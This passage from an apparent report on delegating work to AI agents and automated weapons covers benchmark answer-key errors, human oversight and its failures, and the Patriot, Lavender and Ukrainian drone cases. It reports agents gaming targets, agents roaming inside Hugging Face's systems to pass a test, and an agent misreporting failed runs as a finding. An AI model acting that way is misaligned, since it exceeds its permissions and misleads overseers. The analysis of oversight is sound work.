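A test can reject good work as well as accept bad work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. Specialists wrote the problems by applying known techniques to new cases, and a typical one would take a leading expert about a day or less. Every answer was a hard-to-guess number or list of numbers rather than a formula, because the same formula can be written in many ways and an AI judge comparing formulas might make mistakes.

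GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Chandra and colleagues at first thought it had made several more mistakes. When they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions, and the corrected solutions matched the model's in every case. Two questions also hadn't fully specified which conventions to use, so they changed the marking to accept the agents' choices. No model solved the remaining problem, whose solution depends partly on bending the terms of the question.

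People who correct a solution after seeing somebody else's answer may be biased towards it, but two answers are unlikely to match by coincidence when the number is hard to guess. A more serious concern is that the specialists had less reason to recheck a solution when the model agreed with it, so any mistake that the model and a specialist both made could remain.

As agents improve, errors in the answer key account for a larger share of the disagreements between agent and key. If an agent gets 2% of answers wrong, the key gets 4% wrong, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 6% of the questions, and the key will be wrong in about two-thirds of those cases. Anyone who trusts the key will then reject more correct answers than wrong ones. A company that lets its agent keep revising until it matches the key may also teach it the key's mistakes. This helps explain why Kinniment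 and colleagues say capabilities are getting harder to measure as they improve.

A correct key would still cover only part of a physicist's job. Chandra and colleagues point out that researchers first have to choose a good question and turn it into a calculation. In the team's experience, agents asked to suggest new problems focus too much on details that people find uninteresting. The team didn't measure this, and other physicists may have had better results. But a company could make a similar mistake by giving an agent a perfectly checked calculation that answers the wrong question.

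### Passing the test without doing the job

An agent can also pass a test without achieving the test's purpose, which researchers call specification gaming. Suppose a company tells its payment agent to leave no invoice unpaid for more than two days. The agent can meet this target by paying every invoice immediately, including forged ones. It can do this just by pursuing the target, without being malicious or even understanding that it is cheating.

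Persistence alone can have a similar effect. If a test wrongly accepts 1% of bad results and an agent submits 300 independent attempts at an impossible task, there is a 95% chance that at least one will pass. Any such pass would be false, so an operator who looks only at the passing result would be misled. The figures in the table above are for a test that catches a fixed share of bad results, but an agent that learns from each rejection can lower that share.

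The Hugging Face breach is a real example, if OpenAI is right that its agents were trying to solve the test. Schipper (2026) writes in *Eight reports, one bar* that the agents spent days inside Hugging Face's systems. A solution found that way might have earned a high score, but the score would no longer have measured what the test was meant to measure.

A sharper criterion can make this kind of failure harder to notice. If a manager tells an agent to "handle the invoices sensibly", nobody can be sure how well it is doing, so somebody will probably check its work. If the target is to pay invoices within two days and the agent always does, the manager sees a perfect record and may raise the agent's spending limit. The target helps the manager find late payments, but not fraudulent ones.

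Agents can also be confidently wrong without gaming anything. In one of Epoch's research tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on the length of their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Hong and colleagues describe how it then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A check that the experiment had run and produced a result would have passed, so someone had to judge whether the result meant anything.

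In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) saw a similar problem in a longer project. They asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the agents had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Owen and Bye conclude that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D, "but it will claim otherwise".

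### Adding more checks

Adding a second test can be worthwhile even when its mistakes are far from independent of the first test's. If two tests each miss 20% of bad results and their mistakes are independent, only 4% get past both. If the second test misses half of what gets past the first, 10% get past both, which is still half as many as with one test.

The evidence that clear success criteria make delegation safe is strongest when the checks are of different kinds. METR's maintainers found problems in about half of the code that had passed automatic tests. In theoretical physics, comparing the agent's answers with those of specialists exposed mistakes that the specialists had missed on their own. The result on the Exponential Time Hypothesis would fail only if the machine-checked proof, Anthropic's separate refutation and the simpler proofs by other researchers were all wrong.

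Using AI models as checkers is less reassuring. Epoch found that models preferred their own output to better human work, so a model is a poor judge of whether its own report is good enough. A second model may do better, but Kim and colleagues found that models often choose the same wrong answer, so it may also make the same mistakes as the first. When a lot of money is at stake, it also makes sense to keep some checks secret from the agent so that it can't tailor its work to them.

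People get tired and change their standards. Schipper judged eight reports in an AI safety competition, seven of them in one evening, and a script he had written to monitor his scoring showed that his standard had dropped by three-quarters of a level. One judge is very little evidence about others, but a company could easily check for the same drift by having its reviewers score a few results twice.

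Reviewing only a sample saves effort, but it catches common faults much more reliably than rare ones. Suppose a company holds its payments for a day while a clerk reviews a random fifth of them, and the clerk recognises 80% of the forgeries in that sample. Each forgery has a 16% chance of being caught, so a single forgery will probably get through. If ten arrive in one day, the clerk has about an 83% chance of spotting at least one and stopping the whole batch.

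## Can human oversight make up for an unsuitable task?

When an agent makes too many mistakes and no automatic test can catch them, the operator often has a person approve its actions or watch it work.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that human oversight reduces risk only if the overseer has the power to affect the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions (including the ability to keep paying attention), and the intention to prevent harm. For example, a clerk who checks for forged invoices needs the power to hold a payment and needs to know more about it than the name and sum on the screen.

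Human oversight tends to be weakest on the tasks that most need it, because its effectiveness depends partly on the task itself. An operator can train good people and give them a working stop button, but those people still cannot undo an irreversible action, will struggle to check a result that is hard to verify, and have no time to think when a task is over in seconds.

Time is the easiest of these limits to calculate. A reviewer who has to approve 100 actions an hour has 36 seconds for each. That is enough to compare a bill with an order if both are on the screen, but not to phone a supplier and ask whether its bank account has changed. If five of the 100 bills each need a ten-minute call, the calls take 50 minutes, which leaves about six seconds for each of the other 95. In practice the reviewer will make fewer calls. The break-even rule for review treated the share of errors a reviewer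 catches as fixed, but that share falls as the queue grows.

### Why attention fails

People also tend to accept a machine's output too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. The reviewer's experience encourages this. If an agent gets one payment in 1,600 wrong, a clerk who checks 100 an hour will come across an error about once every 16 hours. Nearly all of the clerk's careful checks will therefore have the same result as careless ones.

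People sometimes make the opposite mistake and override a machine that is right, especially if they distrust it or are too confident in their own ability. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, notes that researchers still dispute the evidence on both biases. So an operator can't assume that reviewers will always be too trusting, or solve the problem just by telling them all to be more suspicious.

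Watching is harder than approving, because long periods pass in which nothing happens. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about factories and aircraft, reports from earlier experiments that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it.

In 2018, a self-driving car in the US killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, after just under 20 minutes in autonomous mode. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car alerted its driver to take over only 0.2 seconds before the collision. That was too late for anyone to react. An attentive driver might have seen Herzberg earlier without the alert, but the driver had little to do while the car drove itself.

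An alarm can handle some of the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge also considered making operators keep a written log, but observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A clerk who has to type a reason for each of 100 approvals an hour may likewise write "looks fine" every time.

### What automation leaves for people

Bainbridge's main argument was that automation can make the remaining human work harder. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of difficult tasks. The operator also gets less practice, so their skills fade. When the machine fails, they have to take over in a situation that is already going wrong and requires more skill than usual.

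The operator may not know enough about the situation either. Bainbridge described factory operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have this time and must act on very little information.

She also pointed out a contradiction in asking a person to check a computer's decisions when the computer is making them because human judgment isn't good enough. If the two disagree, it isn't clear which is right. She called this kind of checking "an impossible task". The contradiction is less of a problem where checking is much easier than doing, as with adding up four invoices, but it applies to a fraud model that weighs hundreds of signals.

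Her examples are over 40 years old, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the technology. Suppose an agent pays 95 bills out of 100 and sends a clerk the five it is least sure about. An experienced clerk can use their knowledge of ordinary bills to judge the unusual ones, but a clerk hired after the agent arrived may never gain that knowledge. Bainbridge worried about the same thing when she wrote that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have. The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues supported dividing work this way, but it measured accuracy, not how people's skills change over several years.

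Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Similarly, an office could give its clerk a random batch of ordinary bills every week. This practice takes time, which is hardest to justify when the agent performs well. She also recognised that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because people so rarely have to step in.

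### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the results are directly relevant to arrangements in which a person approves what a machine proposes.

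Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

The type of task made a statistically significant difference. When people had to choose between fixed options, the combination did worse than the better of the two (−0.27). When they had to create something, such as text or an image, it seemed to do better (0.19), but there were only 34 such results and the gain wasn't statistically different from zero.

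Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered even more. Combining them improved on both when people were better alone (0.46), but adding a person to a better AI made the result worse (−0.54). One set of experiments used the same design and equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when to trust the machine, a hypothesis that fits both results. If it is right, oversight becomes less useful as agents become better at the task than the people who supervise them.

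Most of the AI systems in these experiments are now very old. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found a loss overall, but no clear effect in either direction in the studies from 2022 and 2023. That might have been a sign that newer systems were easier to work with. However, in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated their analysis for generative AI and again found a loss.

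| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Together, compared with people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Together, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Results behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

The update covers 420 papers, but most of them didn't test the AI alone, so the loss is estimated from 54 experiments. It shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers, with small checks by the researchers. The two losses come from different experiments and so don't show that collaboration is getting worse, but they make it hard to argue that better AI has solved the problem.

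Combinations in which people and AI handled different parts of a task did better than those without such a division. The researchers call this result exploratory, since they ran many comparisons and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. It is at least consistent with the idea that a clerk should decide whether to pay rather than hold a veto over everything.

Average performance is also an incomplete measure of oversight. Suppose an agent gets 99% of payments right, and a reviewer stops 80% of the wrong ones but also holds up 5% of the good ones. Accuracy falls from 99% to about 95%, so the reviewer would look harmful in an experiment that counted only right and wrong answers. At the earlier figures of $10,050 for a wrong payment, $50 for a wrongly rejected bill and $5 for a check, however, the reviewer saves about $73 per payment. The reviewer is useful here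 because stopping a good payment does little harm, whereas a missile crew that wrongly stops an interceptor may lose the ship.

People can also add accuracy by working out their own answer instead of only reviewing the machine's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups combining people and AI were more accurate than medical professionals or AI alone. People and AI made different kinds of errors, which partly cancelled out. But a hospital using this method still has to pay for a full human diagnosis, so it doesn't save much labour.

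### How people supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent, outside experiments. By default, Claude Code asks users to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed.

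This is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder work, which needs more correction. People who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it before their 750th session, leaving the more trusting users behind. Not every interruption catches a mistake, either. The most common reason, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had already had enough help.

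Anthropic also analysed nearly a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built. About 73% appeared to have some human involvement. This is an upper bound, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Human involvement was less common on complex work (67% of actions) than on the simplest work (87%), although errors are harder to spot in complex work. About 0.8% of all actions, or roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that percentage doesn't measure how much harm any of them could do.

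Claude Code sometimes stopped by itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This kind of oversight doesn't require a person to stay alert, but the agent has to recognise when it is unsure. It would not have helped with the experiment in which GPT-6 Astra confidently reported its own failed runs as a finding.

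Anthropic's records cover only agents built on its own models, and they often don't show whether a customer reviewed the work later or whether an action was real or part of a test. Nearly half of the customers' agent actions were in software engineering, where people can test results before using them, so accountants or doctors might supervise agents differently. The figures date from late 2025 and early 2026, and users' habits may have changed since.

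The biggest gap in the figures is the lack of data on harm, so they can't show whether people who approve actions automatically suffer more harmful mistakes than people who approve each step. Anthropic nevertheless advises governments against requiring approval for every action, saying this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The evidence on attention supports that advice, but Anthropic sells agents and benefits from fewer restrictions on them.

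### Twenty seconds for a target

Human review can be hurried even when the decision is whether to kill someone. In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that Israel's army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the passage quoted in Longreads (2024), early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check its reasons or the raw intelligence. One source said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

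The Israeli military denies this, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives and that its information systems are "merely tools for analysts" (The Washington Times, 2024). It has called Lavender simply a database, not a list of confirmed operatives it may attack (Opinio Juris, *Expedient or Reckless?*, 2024). A spokesman said that analysts must examine each target independently, and that an intelligence officer and a field commander must both approve it (UPI, 2024).

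The sources are anonymous, and Fortune (2024) noted that their accounts could not be verified. Part of the disagreement arises because the military describes what its orders required, while the sources describe what they say they did. Analysts can be ordered to examine each target independently without having enough time to do it. If the reports are right, the likely causes of what they describe are automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and fatigue, according to RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence think tank.

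Fortune also cited a reported accuracy of 90% for Lavender. If that figure is right, about 100 of every 1,000 people the system marked were marked wrongly. Checking that a target is male would be quick and consistent, but it would remove only the women among them and leave every civilian man on the list.

Lavender, as the reports describe it, was not an autonomous weapon, because people authorised the strikes. Even as the sources describe it, the process would have satisfied a rule that only requires a human in the loop.

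### Rules that require a person

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can adopt a doubtful algorithm because a person will supervise it, then blame that person when it fails. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could review the justification and the evidence before the agency went ahead.

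Suppose a city wants software to detect benefit fraud, and the software wrongly accuses one family in ten. The council might reject it if there were no oversight rule, but with such a rule officials can promise that a caseworker will review every accusation, and the software goes into use. If the caseworker has three minutes per family and no access to the bank records behind the accusation, the review won't help most of the wrongly accused families, though a named employee will have signed the decision.

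Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed. Human operators have caught automated errors in some settings, and researchers now know more about what helps. In one design, the machine offers a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the machine uses it. Otherwise, a person picks from the set. For some tasks, restricting people's choices this way made decisions more accurate.

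Laux accepts that overseers are unreliable and proposes designing institutions to allow for this, much as democracies limit the power of officials they don't fully trust. Overseers would serve limited terms, important decisions would involve more than one person, and the people affected could challenge the result. Laux also separates overseers who can change a decision before it takes effect from those who audit and correct it afterwards. Auditors have more time and can see patterns across many cases, but they act too late to prevent harm such as a family losing its home.

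Another argument for human oversight is that people notice things nobody thought to put in the rules. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that a targeting system could correctly identify enemy soldiers and still miss a reason not to attack them. They also accept that a person in or on the loop may not be able to intervene, and they treat human judgment as a limited resource.

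These replies show that oversight can work, but they do little for an unsuitable task. They all depend on the overseer having time, information or a later chance to correct the decision, and a task is often unsuitable because it allows none of these. Green therefore seems right to demand evidence beforehand. The same demand is a fair test of broad legal duties such as the EU's oversight requirement for high-risk AI. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), such duties risk producing the appearance of oversight rather than its substance.

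### Designs that give the overseer a chance

Under **staged approval**, an agent asks a person before any irreversible or expensive step and takes the other steps on its own, which leaves the person more time to check the steps that matter. If an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour, a person who must approve all of them has 3.6 seconds for each. If the person approves only the irreversible ones, and these make up 0.8% of the total, as in Anthropic's sample, there are eight to approve, with seven and a half minutes for each.

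The share will be higher in some jobs, and somebody has to classify the steps correctly. An agent might change a supplier's bank details, which is easy to reverse, and ask for approval only when it pays the next bill. By then the false account number looks like part of the company's records. The request for approval should include any recent changes that the payment depends on.

**A delay before irreversible steps** gives people time to intervene, but it helps only if someone has a reason to look for problems during the delay. For example, a company that holds payments to a supplier's new account for a day could automatically message the supplier at its old address, since the supplier is most likely to notice a fraud. An automatic limit on the number of payments per hour also helps. It slows down a malfunctioning agent, as would a clerk who approves everything, but it costs less and doesn't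 suggest that anyone has checked the payments.

**Sampling** lets a reviewer check fewer cases more carefully. Suppose a clerk has an hour to review 100 bills. At 36 seconds per bill, the clerk catches 20% of the forgeries. At three minutes per bill, the clerk catches 80% of the forgeries reviewed but has time for only 20 bills. If those 20 are chosen at random, the clerk catches 16% of all forgeries, slightly fewer than by rushing through all 100. But if the company can pick out the 20 riskiest bills, and these include 60% of the forgeries, the clerk catches 48%. It still makes sense to include a few random checks to estimate how often the agent is wrong.

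**A limit on the number of agents per person** matters because several may need help at once. Management researchers call the number of workers one manager can handle the span of control. Tomašev and colleagues ask how many agents an expert can likewise oversee reliably, without too much fatigue or too many errors. They don't offer a number, and expect it to depend on the field and the stakes.

Suppose each agent needs urgent attention 1% of the time, independently of the others. With five agents, two or more need it at the same moment about 0.1% of the time. With 20 agents, this happens 1.7% of the time. Copies of one model may also run into the same problem together, and then all 20 need attention when the supervisor can help only one. A supervisor of many similar agents should therefore be able to pause them all with a single command.

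Testing the overseer can show whether any of this works. A company could put 50 forged bills in the clerk's queue over a month, with a safeguard to stop any the clerk misses from being paid. If the clerk catches 40, the true catch rate is probably between 67% and 89%. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a machine fail more often to keep its operator alert, because the operator would stop trusting it. That is a serious concern in a cockpit, but it may help if an accounts clerk trusts the agent a little less.

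None of these designs helps much when the action is irreversible and the overseer has only seconds. For failures that fast, Bainbridge advised building a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and not building the system at all if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. This advice is hard to apply to missile defence because people can also die if the system isn't built. In 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft even though their crews could intervene. A crew has little time to think carefully in the seconds before a launch, so it has to make most of its judgments beforehand, about where and when to switch the system to automatic fire and which aircraft might be nearby.

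## Which weapon tasks have been given to machines, and with what results?

An attack has five steps: finding a possible target, identifying it, deciding whether to attack it, striking it and assessing the result. Machines took over the strike first. In the Second World War, some German torpedoes steered themselves towards the noise of a ship's propellers, but a submarine's crew still found the ship and decided to sink it. Radar then took over much of the finding. Militaries have been slower to hand over identifying and deciding, because an error in either can irreversibly destroy the wrong target.

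A few weapons can find and strike targets on their own, and some have been in service for decades. They differ mainly in what they attack and in what else is likely to be nearby.

### Defence at close range

Since 1980, the US Navy has protected ships with Phalanx, a fast-firing gun with its own radar. In automatic mode, it searches for incoming missiles, works out from an object's speed and course whether it threatens the ship, fires, corrects its aim and stops when the threat is gone. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers the last three kilometres in ten seconds, so a sailor who had to approve each burst would often be too late. Instead, the crew decides when to switch automatic fire on and off.

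Shooting down missiles aimed at a warship suits a machine unusually well. The target has nobody aboard, and not much else flies low and fast straight at a warship. Firing at nothing wastes some ammunition, while failing to fire may sink the ship. But the gun can also hit friendly ships nearby. In the 1991 Gulf War, a Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released to look like a target on radar, and several rounds hit the Missouri. The mistake was to leave the gun on automatic with a friendly ship in the line of fire.

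Israel has used Iron Dome against rockets since 2011. A radar tracks each rocket and a computer predicts where it will land. If the rocket is heading for a town, the system proposes an interception, which soldiers normally have a few seconds to authorise. It does not try to stop rockets heading for open ground. An unguided rocket's path is largely fixed soon after launch, so the prediction is fairly reliable, and people can check it against where the rocket lands. Israel also has evidence from thousands of interceptions, far more than most militaries ever get about such a system. Israeli officials often say that it stops around 90% of the rockets it tries to intercept, though outside analysts have disputed such figures.

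Harpy, an Israeli weapon developed by the 1990s, also has a distinctive target, but its setting is much less controlled. It is a loitering munition, a flying bomb that stays in the air while it searches for a target. Its crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. It circles there, possibly for hours, until it detects a radar signal of a type stored in its memory, then dives at the source. Nobody approves the attack on that particular radar, so Harpy is an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, although it long predates today's AI.

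Few things could be mistaken for a military radar signal, but the signal does not show what is beside the radar. A Phalanx crew can see most of the sea that the gun covers, but a Harpy crew has to judge before launch what will be near any radar in the area for the next few hours. The Harpy also destroys itself in the attack, so assessing the result takes another sensor or a person on the ground. There is too little public information about its use to show how often it has hit the wrong thing.

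### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile batteries had a task nearly as narrow as Phalanx's. They were there to stop ballistic missiles, and could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars much as Harpy does. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they shot down two, both friendly, killing three people.

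Patriot has two modes, according to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. These modes correspond to levels 5 and 6 on the scale used by Parasuraman and colleagues. In both modes, the radar detects and classifies an object, people add information from other sources, and an operator can abort a missile in flight.

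The first aircraft was an RAF Tornado. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. Late on 22 March, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The missile killed the pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, David Williams.

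The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules, but that the rules were too weak to protect a friendly aircraft. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were based on many missile models from around the world, not just those Iraq might have, and were broad enough to fit a Tornado starting its descent. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its main communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. With a fuller picture of the airspace, they would have been more likely to recognise the aircraft as friendly. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed,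 but they had been trained to fire early and trust the system.

US Central Command gave a much shorter public explanation. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), officials attributed the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's IFF. The investigators found no negligence by the Patriot crew, and nobody was disciplined or charged.

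Commanders then tried to add a second check before firing. Hawley reports that they put the launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two US Navy F/A-18s back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account. A Patriot battery mistook his aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also detected a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the troops it was defending. Each report made the operators more confident in the others. The command centre ordered the firing of two missiles, which killed White.

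In Hawley's account, the officer in charge instead told the batteries, "Bring your launchers to ready", because he wanted to prepare for an engagement. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The officer either didn't know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. The two accounts may well describe the same order, which Hawley considers equivalent to an order to engage.

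They also differ on what the radar picked up. Hawley attributes the false missile track to electromagnetic interference between radars. He thinks the Patriot missile flew to where the ballistic missile should have been, detected nothing there and homed in on the F/A-18 instead. In that case, the operators may never have known that an aircraft was involved. Under either account, the batteries' agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because similar radars and software can make the same error.

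According to Hawley, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he hadn't aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command eventually decided against disciplinary action.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

Patriot did well at its task of defending against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the nine missiles did damage.

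US Patriot units fired in only 11 engagements, and two of these (18%) were against friendly aircraft. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, calls that rate unacceptable. With so few engagements, the long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 52%.

The same errors look rare relative to the number of friendly flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down one aircraft for every 20,500 flights. The board pointed out that with some 60 batteries in the field, there may have been millions of occasions when one could have detected a friendly aircraft. That would make the error rate on each occasion tiny.

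Both figures are right, because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. For friendly aircraft to make up only 1% of engagements under these conditions, Patriot could have shot down only about one in every 450,000 flights. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have been about 0.2% of engagements. The board similarly said that the crews' largely automatic operation of Patriot would have been needed in a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

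Part of the mismatch dated back decades. An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the logic for Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Very little else flies there, and in a nuclear war the US would have accepted a high risk of mistakes. Patriot had in effect the same task in a different operating domain, lower down among aircraft.

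Patriot crews were first told not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War they needed it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to control each engagement. Hawley says the Army came out of that war overconfident and reduced its crews' training and experience. Later tests showed that Patriot could misclassify what it tracked, but the crews' training didn't cover this. Crews also trained mostly against ballistic missiles. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing which warned that some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air "have atrophied".

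Hawley is not neutral, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992 and the shootdowns proved him right. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board, which had given no such warning, also criticised the crews' reliance on the system. The board recommended giving operators more control.

Taking authority away from the Patriot batteries was also risky. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to get permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. The coalition was lucky that Iraq fired no more missiles for Patriot to stop.

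In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg also misidentified a friendly aircraft, shooting down a US Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea (The Aviationist, *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment*, 2025). Navy officials said the shootdown was preventable. This case is weaker evidence about automation than the Patriot cases, since people can misidentify an aircraft without a machine's help.

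### Holding a target in Ukraine

In Ukraine, machine vision mostly guides drones through the final stage of an attack, which soldiers call the "last mile". A pilot flies the drone by video, then finds and selects a target. Software then keeps the target in view and steers the drone into it, even if jamming or a hill cuts the radio link. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that until now, neither side has used machine vision at scale for anything beyond this stage.

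The pilot therefore finds and identifies the target and decides whether to attack, and the machine carries out the strike. Under the US directive, such a drone is semi-autonomous because an operator has selected the individual target. The software only has to work out where the chosen object is now, which is easier than working out what it is. It can still switch to tracking a similar object nearby. If the link is gone, the pilot also can't call off the attack when a civilian car pulls up beside the target. The shorter the last stretch of the flight, the less time there is for this to happen.

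CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says that software for recognising targets and helping drones navigate is routine in Ukraine. Hitting one target with one drone still takes three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides on the attack. The paper says that no one has yet fielded a drone that can do everything from planning its route to choosing its target, and that Russia's V2U comes closest, but it later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The two statements may define full autonomy differently, but the discrepancy is a good reason to be careful with claims about what either army has.

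Mykhailo Fedorov, while he was Ukraine's defence minister, told Resilience Media that the ministry aimed to put machine vision and AI on "100%" of its frontline drones. Public accounts contain much more about such plans than about hit rates, so it isn't possible to compare these drones with ones that pilots steer all the way.

### The test near Bakhmut

The best-known claim that a machine chose to attack people on its own comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), summarising a New Scientist report, says that ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut about two years earlier with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. Two Russian soldiers reportedly died. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying of the drones, "We just launch it and we know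 everything will be dead".

Kyiv has not confirmed the test. It officially maintains that it doesn't field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, and its rules prohibit using AI in the final stage of an attack. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says the drones reportedly cut their communications link before searching for targets. Weapons used this way may leave no video or operator's log, so outsiders would struggle to check who died or what the drones had detected. If the link was cut, any count of the dead must have come from another source.

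Kokhanovskyy is in a position to know what happened, but he also has reasons to publicise it. He thinks Ukraine should relax its rules, and he is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs people only for the last step. Fedorov later said that Ukraine was testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets, which makes Kokhanovskyy's claim somewhat more plausible but doesn't confirm the deaths near Bakhmut. No deaths have been reported from the Crimean tests.

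This also may not have been the first such attack. In 2021, a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used drones able to attack without a link to an operator, though it didn't establish that the drones had killed anyone while operating without that link.

If Kokhanovskyy's description is accurate, the drones were restricted to a limited area but told to destroy everything in it. That instruction leaves hardly anything to identify, so a drone could follow it perfectly and kill a medic or a soldier trying to surrender. Whoever drew the boundary would have to distinguish legitimate targets from everyone else, and could do so only as well as they knew who was inside. A high hit rate would not show that the drones had hit the right people.

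### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

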